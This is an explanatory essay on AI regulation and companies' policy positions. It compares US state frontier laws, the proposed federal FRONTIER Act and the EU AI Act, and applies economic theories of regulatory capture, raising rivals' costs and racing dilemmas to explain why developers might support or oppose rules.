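# Why AI developers support or oppose particular regulations, and how to analyse their policy positions

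## What AI rules regulate, and what a company's position on them is

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws and official orders that govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. In the United States most of these laws come from the states, since Congress has not yet passed a general AI law. The European Union has one AI Act for all its members. Companies try to influence these rules by testifying, publishing proposals, funding campaigns, suing, and sometimes endorsing a rule that will bind them. Critics accuse companies that resist a rule of protecting their profits, and those that welcome one of trying to shut out competitors.

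Either accusation can be true. Checking one takes some knowledge of how the company makes money and exactly what the rule would require it to do.

### Kinds of company

Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. All three keep their leading models closed, which means they hold the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) on servers they control and sell access by subscription or usage. A closed developer can monitor what its customers do with a model, refuse requests, or withdraw the model.

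An open-weight developer gives that up. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China publish weights that anyone can download and run, and seek income from hosting, support and custom work. Policy researcher Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that such developers often cannot monitor use, and that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing. So a duty to monitor users places very different burdens on the two kinds of developer, even when it is worded the same for both.

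Suppliers include Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power. Their revenue grows with the total amount of AI training and use, whoever does it, and some of the rules that matter most to them do not mention models. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

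A much larger group of firms builds products on models that someone else trained. It usually includes companies selling software that ranks job applicants, and banks with chatbots. Lawyers call a firm that uses an AI system a "deployer", and rules on hiring or lending apply to deployers first. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many young companies of all these kinds, so they have reason to care about a rule that covers none of those companies today but would cover one if that company succeeded.

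Large companies fall into more than one category. Google trains closed models, publishes smaller open-weight ones, designs chips and rents out computing power. Its interest in a bill depends on the net effect across these businesses, and the same bill can help some of them and hurt others.

### Use, model or company

A rule's regulatory target is the thing its duties attach to. An application rule is a narrow rule that targets a particular use of AI, whichever model is behind it. One example is Colorado's SB 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which in May 2026 replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that act had taken effect. Duties arise when such technology materially influences a decision about a person in an area such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or education, according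 to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Model size is irrelevant, so an employer who ranks applicants with a modest program can fall under the law, while someone who writes poems with the largest model does not.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have regulated AI models themselves. Before starting to train a "covered model", a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, whatever its intended use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), his stated concerns were about which models it covered.

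One section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* regulates companies. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Each company also pays a share of the scheme's running costs. These duties stay the same however many models the company releases.

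The New York law still identifies companies by their models, because it covers a developer only if it trains a large enough one. Most recent American laws on advanced AI combine the two targets in this way. They are frontier rules, meaning rules that apply only to the most capable models or to the companies that train them. Ball would shift the focus further towards the company. He argues that developers now adjust a model's weights almost weekly, which makes a corporation a more stable target for a law than a model.

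### Thresholds

California's SB 53, the New York act, Illinois's SB 315 and the main federal bill all start from the same threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed it, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Ball's other complaint about model thresholds is that, as the frontier moves, a fixed line comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He adds that many early thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, because much of their improvement came from extra training after the main run. The newer texts count that later training.

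A second threshold, set in dollars, determines which developers have the heavier duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "large" frontier developer as one whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York had planned to use a model's training cost ($100 million of computing) but switched to California's test in a late negotiation. The switch moved part of the law's target from the model to the company.

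The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two tiers, each with a test of revenue and a test of spending on AI development over the past 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The choice of test changes which companies are covered. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would be "large" under the federal bill but escape California's heavier duties. A supermarket chain that trained one enormous model for $300 million would face California's heavier duties but would not be "large" under the federal bill. The official in charge could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

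### Instruments

Disclosure rules are the lightest form of AI regulation. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The company decides most of what its framework promises, but New York and Illinois can fine it for breaking those promises, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. These fines give a cautious company a reason to promise little.

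From 2028, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A company that has made only weak commitments can pass this audit by keeping them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar audit. For very large developers, it adds an assessment, at least every six months, of whether the safeguards are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

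A licensing rule forbids an activity until an official approves it, and none of the American laws and bills in the table below would license developers. New York's filing resembles a licence in form, but the company supplies only names, addresses, owners and a fee. The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors. The bill's harshest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then by renewable orders of 90 days. The same section says that no federal official, including the President, may restrict a model on that ground in any other way, which is a protection a developer might well want.

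Liability takes effect through the courts after harm has occurred. SB 1047 would have placed liability on model developers, as the law firm Pillsbury noted while the bill awaited the governor's decision. New York and Illinois created no right for private people to sue under their acts. Ball, by contrast, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse in exchange for volunteering for private certification.

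### Level of government

Crowell & Moring reads the three state frontier laws as binding any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major developer. A federal law gives a company a single version of the rule and leaves fewer legislatures able to tighten it. The industry usually argues for a federal law by pointing to the number of legislatures. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by CCIA's economist of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

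Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The word "new" could lead to disputes over whether existing laws are covered. The Act would not affect state rules on deployers and users, on the protection of minors, or on the state's own purchases. It would thus displace state frontier rules and keep most application rules, so a company's view of the clause should depend on which kind costs it more.

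On November 19, 2026, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns the clause into floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), weaker state laws would be overridden. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. Illinois takes a gentler approach, letting a developer satisfy the state law by complying with a federal one that the state has designated as equivalent.

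### The laws and bills

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. New York delayed enforcement of the RAISE Act until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by January 2027.

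The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. One part covers "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Another covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the May 2026 political agreement to delay the Act. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk part.

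| Law or bill | Target | Threshold | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Model | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; audits; liability | Dead: governor's veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Model and company | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Published framework; incident reports in 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
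| New York RAISE Act | Model and company | Same as SB 53 | Framework; incident reports in 72 hours; company filing | Law; applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model and company | Same as SB 53 | Framework; incident reports in 72 hours; company filing; yearly audit | Law; applies from January 1, 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act (SB 26-189) | Use | None by model size | Notice, correction of data, human review in some cases | Law; applies from January 1, 2027 |
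| EU AI Act, high-risk part | Use | Listed uses and products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Law; duties start December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose part | Model | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for the largest models, risk assessment and incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model and company | 10²⁶ operations; two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework, audit, incident reports; licensed assessors for the top tier | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |

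### Interest, preference, position and intention

Saying that a company "wants" a rule can mean at least four things. The company's interest is what would make it better off, whether or not anyone there thinks so. Its preference is how it ranks the possible rules, given its interests and beliefs. Its position is what it publicly says or does about a proposed rule. Its intention is its leaders' reason for taking that position.

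Suppose a developer has earned $3 billion over the past three years and spent $8 billion on AI. Under the FRONTIER Act it counts as large but not very large, so it would need a framework and a yearly audit, while its bigger rivals would also pay for assessments twice a year. Suppose too that its corporate customers would buy more from a developer with a clean audit, by enough to cover the cost. It would then be in the company's interest for the bill to pass. But its managers mistakenly expect it to grow into the top tier within a year, so they rank no new law first, a state disclosure law second and the FRONTIER Act last. That ranking is the company's preference. Its position is its public endorsement of a state bill copied from SB 53. The chief executive backed that bill with the intention of keeping several senior researchers, who had threatened to resign if the company opposed all regulation.

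An outsider sees the endorsement and, with the bill's text and the company's accounts, could make a fair estimate of the interest. Neither the endorsement nor those documents would reveal the managers' mistaken forecast or the threatened resignations. A newspaper that reported "developer wants state regulation" would be wrong about both the interest and the preference, even if every fact it cited was accurate. It is hard to know how much can be inferred about a preference from a position, and evidence about one of the four is only indirect evidence about the others.

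### Regulatory capture

Most company endorsements of regulation face the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. A critic making this charge has to show that the rule serves the public worse than a realistic alternative would, that it favours the industry, and that the industry brought this about.

A company's support for a rule does not by itself show regulatory capture. The rule may serve the public as well, much as air traffic control serves both airlines and passengers. The company may back a bad rule that is never adopted, or legislators may write a rule that favours the industry without any prompting. An industry can also capture a government by preventing regulation. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests that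 profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported.

Colorado's rewrite of its 2024 AI act shows how much evidence a charge of regulatory capture requires. The new law drops companies' duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old act, and the legislature acted before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Goodwin's lawyers describe the rewrite as a response to mounting concern about overregulation, worked out by a bipartisan committee. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* calls the act a prime target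 of the Trump administration, so pressure from Washington, rather than from industry, could explain the change. xAI's lawsuit is some evidence that a company tried to change the law. A charge of capture also requires evidence that the old duties would have protected people in Colorado better than the new ones will, which the lawsuit doesn't provide.

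## Economic theory: when a company gains from being regulated

Nearly every rule costs money to follow, and since the 1970s economists have tried to explain why a company would ask for one. Most of their explanations involve harm to a competitor, but a company can also gain from a rule that hurts nobody else in the industry.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The best-known statement on this subject comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits most from it. He started from the power to coerce, which governments have and companies lack. An industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, fix prices, or hold back substitute products, as butter producers might want to do with margarine.

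Stigler argued that industries with political power usually ask for benefits other than cash, because every newcomer can claim a share of a subsidy. American oil refiners obtained quotas on imported oil that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners if they hadn't had to share it with new entrants. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start since Congress created it in 1938.

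He argued that legislators agree to this because each voter loses too little to study the issue, while the industry gains enough to reward legislators with votes and money. He assumed that everyone involved pursues their own interests rationally. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. As he expected, the limits were tighter where rail journeys were short and looser where many farmers owned trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these two factors and road quality explained about half the variation between states. His test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, and he admitted that more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

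ProMarket's fiftieth-anniversary essay on Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler is also associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it appears nowhere in the article. Sam Peltzman, the economist who extended Stigler's theory, offered a softer version. He thinks a rule can do good on balance and still favour big companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman's version seems more useful for AI, where a rule could both reduce the risk of catastrophe and entrench the leading developers.

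### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler's theory covers whole industries. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why one company would want a rule that its competitors hate. It models a market with one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors, each too small to affect the price. The dominant firm can raise the fringe's production costs, for example by lobbying for a mandatory product standard. The fringe then produces less, and the price rises. The dominant firm's profit increases if the price rises by more than its own average cost does at the output it was already producing.

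How far the price rises depends on customers and on the fringe. Suppose that a price increase of one dollar would lead the fringe to supply s more units and customers to buy d fewer. If the rule adds c dollars to the fringe's cost of making one more unit, and the dominant firm keeps its output the same, then

price increase = c × s / (s + d)

If c is $10, s is 3 and d is 1, the price rises by $7.50. The dominant firm therefore profits if the rule adds less than $7.50 to its own average cost. If customers would give up the product at the slightest price increase, d is very large, the price hardly moves and the firm gains nothing.

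A company can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in business. That makes the strategy safer than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss now in the hope of a monopoly later. Salop and Scheffman add that a product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Their model, though, is about the cost of producing one more unit, which many AI rules barely affect. A yearly audit costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak (2015) modelled costs of this kind in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* and found that a company can gain from raising them even if its own go up by as much as everyone else's.

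### An incumbent, an entrant and an exemption

Suppose an incumbent earns 1,000 a year when it competes with an entrant and 1,030 when it has the market to itself. The entrant earns 15. A new rule then costs each company 20 a year. The entrant would now lose 5 a year, so it leaves. The incumbent pays 20 but gains 30 from the entrant's departure, so its earnings rise by 10 to 1,010, even though the rule costs both companies the same amount.

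Now suppose the legislature exempts the entrant. The entrant stays, and the incumbent pays 20 for nothing and nets 980.

| Rule | What the entrant does | Incumbent's net profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays and earns 15 | 1,000 |
| Costs each firm 10 | Stays and earns 5 | 990 |
| Costs each firm 20 | Leaves | 1,010 |
| Costs each firm 35 | Leaves | 995 |
| Costs the incumbent 20, exempts the entrant | Stays and earns 15 | 980 |

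The incumbent gains only if compliance costs more than 15, the amount needed to drive out the entrant, but less than 30, the amount the entrant's departure is worth to the incumbent. It does worst when it has to comply and the entrant doesn't. So a company that wants a rule to protect it from competitors should oppose exemptions for small firms. If it asks for both the rule and such an exemption, either it has misjudged its interest or it wants the rule for some other reason.

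Hviid and Olczak extend the result to markets with several similar firms. Their extension requires each exit to benefit the remaining firms more than the previous exit did, which is the case in most standard models of competition among a few firms. In one textbook case, a lone firm earns 36 before fixed costs, two firms earn 16 each, three earn 9 each, and four earn less than 6 each. If fixed costs are 6, the market can support three firms, which net 3 each. If a rule raises fixed costs to 9, one firm leaves and the other two net 7 each.

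This strategy depends on some firm leaving the market. Hviid and Olczak assume that the firm behind the rule will stay, and that its rivals understand this. With three developers of about the same strength, nobody can be sure which will stay, and a company that lobbies for expensive duties may turn out to be the one that can't afford them. Protection from competition therefore explains support for regulation better when it comes from a secure leader than from a developer struggling to keep up.

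### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can't openly ask a legislature to bankrupt its competitors, so it needs a more acceptable reason for the regulation it wants. Often someone else is already supplying one. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how this works. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules and attacked the costly ones. He expected industry to be grateful, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

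The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle predicts that interest groups gain most from regulation when a public concern is widely shared and the "solution" also moves money to an organised group. The Baptists in his theory are sincere, and they may be right about the harm. A company's profit from a rule is therefore no evidence that the danger is imaginary, and its motives can't be inferred from the sincerity of the campaigners on its side.

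Yandle returned to the theory 16 years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which advises looking at the details of a rule, because the details win over the bootleggers. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His clues include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, grandfather clauses, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. The 1977 Clean Air Act required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even plants burning clean coal. This pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because buyers had less reason to switch to cleaner coal from the west.

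The gains can be large. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly profit rose 81% to $86.6 million.

An AI law could contain similar clues, such as an exemption for models already on the market or a requirement to use a safety technique that one developer has patented. Anyone can check a bill for such clauses without knowing what the developer's executives intend.

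### Two developers in a race

A company may also have entirely selfish reasons for wanting a rule that would make the industry safer. The table shows what two developers, A and B, get when each chooses between caution and haste. The first number is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developer A gets 4 from haste and 3 from caution if developer B is cautious, and 2 from haste and 1 from caution if B is hasty. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. Neither will slow down alone, but both would gain from a rule that made them both slow down. A developer could support such a rule out of self-interest, concern for safety, or both. We should expect a developer in this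 position to call for regulation while racing ahead, so doing both doesn't necessarily make it a hypocrite.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described AI development in the same way, saying that developers would all be better off cooperating on safety but each believes it is in its interest to defect (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance might make frontier developers richer as well as the public safer, because one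 careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation with an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

For larger groups, Schelling asked for the smallest number of participants who would gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else carried on. If five developers are racing and any three would gain by slowing down together, a law can leave out two and still benefit the other three. If they would gain only when all five slow down, the law fails if one of them is in a country beyond its reach. A developer that wants a law for this reason cares a great deal that it covers anyone capable of joining the race. It has little reason to object to an exemption for a firm far from the frontier, but that exemption can defeat the rule's purpose for an incumbent seeking protection from competition.

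The game assumes that firms do better if both are cautious than if both rush, which isn't necessarily true. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms whose payoffs depend on the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, both hold back without government intervention.

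Their equations also show when two firms level with safety would earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing for ever. The condition is

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The difference α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow if both race, so the right-hand side is the growth they give up by holding back. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, holding back pays only when the risk is above 5% a year. Below that, a law that slowed both firms would make both poorer, and a purely selfish developer should oppose it.

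These firms care about a catastrophe only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. A developer with that concern could therefore support a slowdown at a level of risk where its shareholders would lose from it. Critics of the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development suspect instead that intervention would mainly protect incumbents, a view Fudenberg and Koh mention.

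In the model, developers also have a reason to support disclosure rules. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep their latest systems secret for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A developer might want its rivals to disclose what they have built for that reason alone, even if compliance cost those rivals nothing.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

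Audits and paperwork are mostly fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in sales and 1% of the revenue of one with $500 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the number of users and the harm they suffer, so the developer with the most users has the most to lose. That developer also has the most money for plaintiffs to collect, while a small developer might go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe.

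Hviid and Olczak observe that compliance costs typically don't depend on output, which makes them suitable for driving out rivals. Raising costs that vary with output is usually unprofitable unless the rivals' costs rise by more than the company's own. Yandle made a similar point about pollution taxes when he asked whether anyone could think of a firm that had lobbied for more taxes. A large company seeking protection from rivals should therefore support audits, whose cost is largely fixed, and oppose liability, which tends to grow with use. Small developers might well prefer the reverse, since a start-up with few users and assets may fear a fixed annual bill more than a lawsuit.

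A developer that only wanted to escape the race would have less reason to distinguish between audits and liability, because either could make rushing more expensive for everyone. A large developer's support for audits and opposition to liability is therefore some evidence for the protection story, but it is weak evidence because any company would prefer a small, predictable cost to an unlimited one. Under Ball's trade of certification for legal protection, developers would exchange a cost that grows for one that is largely fixed, and the biggest developers would have the most to gain.

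In practice, the smallest companies may not bear the heaviest regulatory burden. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance work is about 47% greater at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* adds that medium-sized firms also bore a burden 18% greater than large ones. Fixed costs help explain why the burden falls as medium-sized firms grow large. The researchers also point to tiered rules and uneven enforcement, which could explain why the smallest firms bear less. These figures cover regulation in general, not AI, but they suggest that a frontier rule would burden a developer that has just crossed the threshold more than it would a start-up or Google.

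### Supporting a mild rule to avoid a harsh one

A company may support a law that would reduce its earnings in order to avoid the risk of a harsher one. Suppose it would earn 100 with no new law, 95 under a mild law and 70 under a harsh one. If the mild law fails, the company thinks there is a 30% chance that a harsh one will pass, perhaps after an accident. Its expected earnings without the mild law are 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, which is less than 95, so it supports the mild law. It would do so whenever it put the chance of the harsh law above one in six. This holds even if the mild law doesn't hurt competitors and the company doesn't believe it will make anyone safer.

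Yandle makes a similar argument about pollution. Under the common law, judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Industry preferred uniform federal standards, especially because they were stricter for new plants than for old ones.

Supporting a mild law to avoid a harsh one works only if the mild law makes the harsh one less likely. It could make it more likely, by giving legislators a text to tighten later. Preemption removes much of that doubt about state laws, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have offered it. Trahan's floor preemption would let states set stricter rules, so a developer would pay to comply with the federal law and still be exposed to stricter state ones. Developers that supported the bill mainly to hold off state laws should lose interest in her version, but those that wanted a federal minimum for everyone would not have that reason to drop their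 support.

Companies can also move operations to a country with lighter rules. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe how the country then shares in the gains through jobs and exports, which encourages it to keep its rules light. Their example is Ireland's relationship with large technology companies. They treat this arrangement as a form of regulatory capture, but stress that it isn't inevitable, because other governments can apply their own laws across borders.

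### Do frontier rules protect incumbents?

At first sight, the American frontier laws do little to protect large developers from competition, because their revenue thresholds spare small developers the heavier duties. This matches the case in the entry example where the entrant is exempt and the incumbent ends up with 980. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds often exempt firms from burdensome compliance in order to foster innovation. Supporting SB 53 would therefore be a poor way for a large developer to eliminate start-ups.

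The developers above the threshold may not be easy to drive out either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford the scrutiny, since compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. A fixed cost drives out only firms whose expected profit is smaller than the cost. A start-up that hopes to grow has to consider the duties it would face later, but it will face them only if it succeeds. If it has a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold, a duty costing 20 reduces its expected profit by 2, so a start-up that expects to earn 15 still enters.

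Ball worries about a central AI regulator partly because it could be captured. But he says technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. He seems more concerned that lawyers, the healthcare industry and other established professions could press a regulator to restrict AI products that compete with them. AI developers would then be in the position of the margarine makers in Stigler's example, whose product butter producers wanted to suppress.

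Defenders of the protection story can reasonably reply that thresholds can change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* says the computing threshold should rise over time, but a number in a statute stays fixed until someone changes it, and it covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. A legislature could also choose a lower figure, as the European Union did. An incumbent could accept a generous exemption to get a law passed and then lobby to narrow it.

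The exemption for small developers fits Stigler's observation that small firms do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Legislators may exempt small developers because the law would not pass otherwise, so the final text is a poor guide to what the large companies wanted. Their comments on earlier drafts are better evidence, particularly any request to lower or remove the threshold below which developers are exempt.

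A leading developer's most threatening competitor is probably another leading developer, or a newcomer with billions of dollars from investors. The FRONTIER Act's lower tier would cover many such newcomers while their revenue was still modest. Companies like these can afford an audit, but a duty to monitor or withdraw released models could force an open-weight developer to abandon its business model. A closed developer would pay little extra to comply, much like the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's product-standard example.

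Protection from competitors is therefore a much more plausible motive for supporting some frontier duties than others. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, which an open-weight developer can do about as easily as a closed one. A large closed developer that supports such a law gains little protection from it. But a duty to control models after their release, with no exception for open weights, could remove some of that developer's strongest competitors.

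## Theory of the target: rules on model developers or rules on uses

Many AI products are made by two firms that depend on each other. One trains a general model, and the other adapts it for hospitals, law firms or travel agencies. A safety rule can bind the first firm, the second or both, and each firm has reason to care which of them it binds.

### A developer, a specialist and a regulator

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat this as a game. A developer trains a model and brings it to a level of safety b₀. A specialist then adapts the model for its own market and raises its safety to b₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the two firms' joint revenue is r × b₁. The developer keeps a share d of it and the specialist keeps the rest:

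developer's payoff = d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares mean that each further increase in safety costs more than the last. Before either firm invests, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the developer's model, the specialist's product, or both. A floor on the developer corresponds to a frontier rule, and a floor on the specialist corresponds to an application rule. Either firm can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

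Suppose that r = 2, d = 0.5 and c₀ = c₁ = 0.5, and that the firms can't change the revenue share. The developer then gets b₁ − ½b₀², and the specialist gets b₁ − ½(b₁ − b₀)².

With no rule, the specialist adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it earns, so it adds 1. The developer knows this and expects to get b₀ + 1 − ½b₀², which is highest when b₀ = 1. The product then has a safety of 2, and each firm gets 2 − ½ × 1² = 1.5.

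Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.9 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's safety without the rule. The developer can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the floor. The specialist gets 1.9 − ½ × 1.9² = 0.095, just enough to keep it in business. The developer gets the full 1.9, compared with 1.5 before. Without the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have ended up with a product of safety 1 and a payoff of 1. The rule guarantees it a safer product than that without any investment, so it stops investing and the product ends up less safe than it was with no rule, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

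A floor of 1.5 on the developer alone has the opposite effect on the two firms. The specialist still adds 1, so safety rises to 2.5. The developer gets 2.5 − ½ × 1.5² = 1.375 and the specialist gets 2.5 − ½ × 1² = 2.

Finally, suppose the regulator sets floors of 1.5 for the developer and 3 for the specialist. Each firm has to add 1.5, and each earns 3 − ½ × 1.5² = 1.875. The product is safer than in any of the other cases, and both firms earn more than they did with no rule.

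### Each firm prefers a rule on the other

In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 on the specialist makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor has this effect however the firms split the revenue, provided each gets a share. In one of their illustrations, a developer supplies three specialists, and a floor on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

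Only weak rules backfire, but the developer can gain from strict ones too. If the floor is above 2, the specialist would quit unless the developer did some of the work, so the developer does just enough to keep it from quitting. The developer does best with a floor of 4.5, where it invests 1.5 and gets 4.5 − ½ × 1.5² = 3.375, while the specialist invests 3 and gets 4.5 − ½ × 3² = 0. Safety more than doubles, but the specialist's profit falls to zero. The developer would be worse off than with no rule only if the floor were above about 7.1.

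Both firms gain from the floors, but they can't get the same result by simply agreeing to invest that much. Suppose each promises to add 1.5. Once the developer has done so, the specialist can get 2 instead of 1.875 by adding only 1. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest the 1.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but between a supplier and its customer instead of two rivals. A rule makes both promises credible. In this example, floors of 2 and 4 would be best for the pair and give each firm 2. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

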